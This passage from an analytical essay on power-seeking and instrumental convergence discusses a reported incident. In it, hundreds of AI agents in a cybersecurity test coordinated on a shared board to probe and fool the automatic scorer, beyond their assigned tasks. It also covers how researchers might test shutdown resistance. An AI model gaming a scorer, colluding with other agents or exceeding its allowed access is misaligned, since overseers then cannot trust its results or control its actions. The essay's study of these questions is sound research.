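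The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it, and less at stealing answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

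This looks like convergence in some respects. Agents with many different tasks sought the same things, including information, access to other computers and one another's help. All of these would be useful for many goals.

But the tasks differed only in their details. Every agent was trying to get a passing score from the same scorer, and knowing how that scorer worked would be useless for almost any other goal. The agents also shared their plans and ran on a small number of models, so the 700 agents are not 700 independent observations, and their goals were certainly not a random sample. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will pursue a means specific to one kind of task, even when this does great harm to others, than that agents with different goals would pursue the same means.

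The test also put the agents under unusual pressure. Some of its tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. Models were also most likely to break the rules in the office tasks where the official procedure could not succeed.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the group. Self-preservation was not their priority. Some had little left to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent that wanted the group to succeed could rationally sacrifice its own run, though one that wanted only its own passing score would gain nothing by doing so. Gallow's Sia could likewise accept her death if the history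 that followed satisfied her goal.

Researchers could test whether the agents would seek access and allies more generally by giving the same models the same opportunities with solvable tasks, or with goals that don't depend on a score. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### When the experimenter supplies the goals

The test proposed at the start of this section would still leave an important question open. Suppose researchers give an agent every possible ranking of the end states it can reach, including shutdown. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly will shut down only when shutdown is ranked first. Its choices will therefore reproduce Turner and colleagues' count of permutations, and it will stay on in a larger share of the rankings if the researchers add end states.

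The result would confirm that the agent is competent and does what it is told. But because the researchers chose the rankings and gave them equal weight, the result would not show how often training produces each kind of goal, which Thorstad says the theorems leave out.

The result might be more informative if the agent stayed on even when shutdown was at the top of its ranking, or if adding end states made no difference to how often it stayed on. Either outcome would mean the agent had a tendency to avoid shutdown that the theorem doesn't explain.

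Most everyday tasks people give agents require the agent to be running. An agent that resisted shutdown during 20 such tasks might do so because each was unfinished, regardless of how many end states it could reach. Researchers would need to exclude this simpler explanation first. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that choosing between explanations requires an explicit model of what a system believes about its situation and what outcomes it is trying to bring about, but say they did not manage to construct one.

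Developers can measure how often a particular system resists shutdown, or try to prevent it from doing so, without such a model, but they need one to predict what the system will do with goals and options that nobody has tested.
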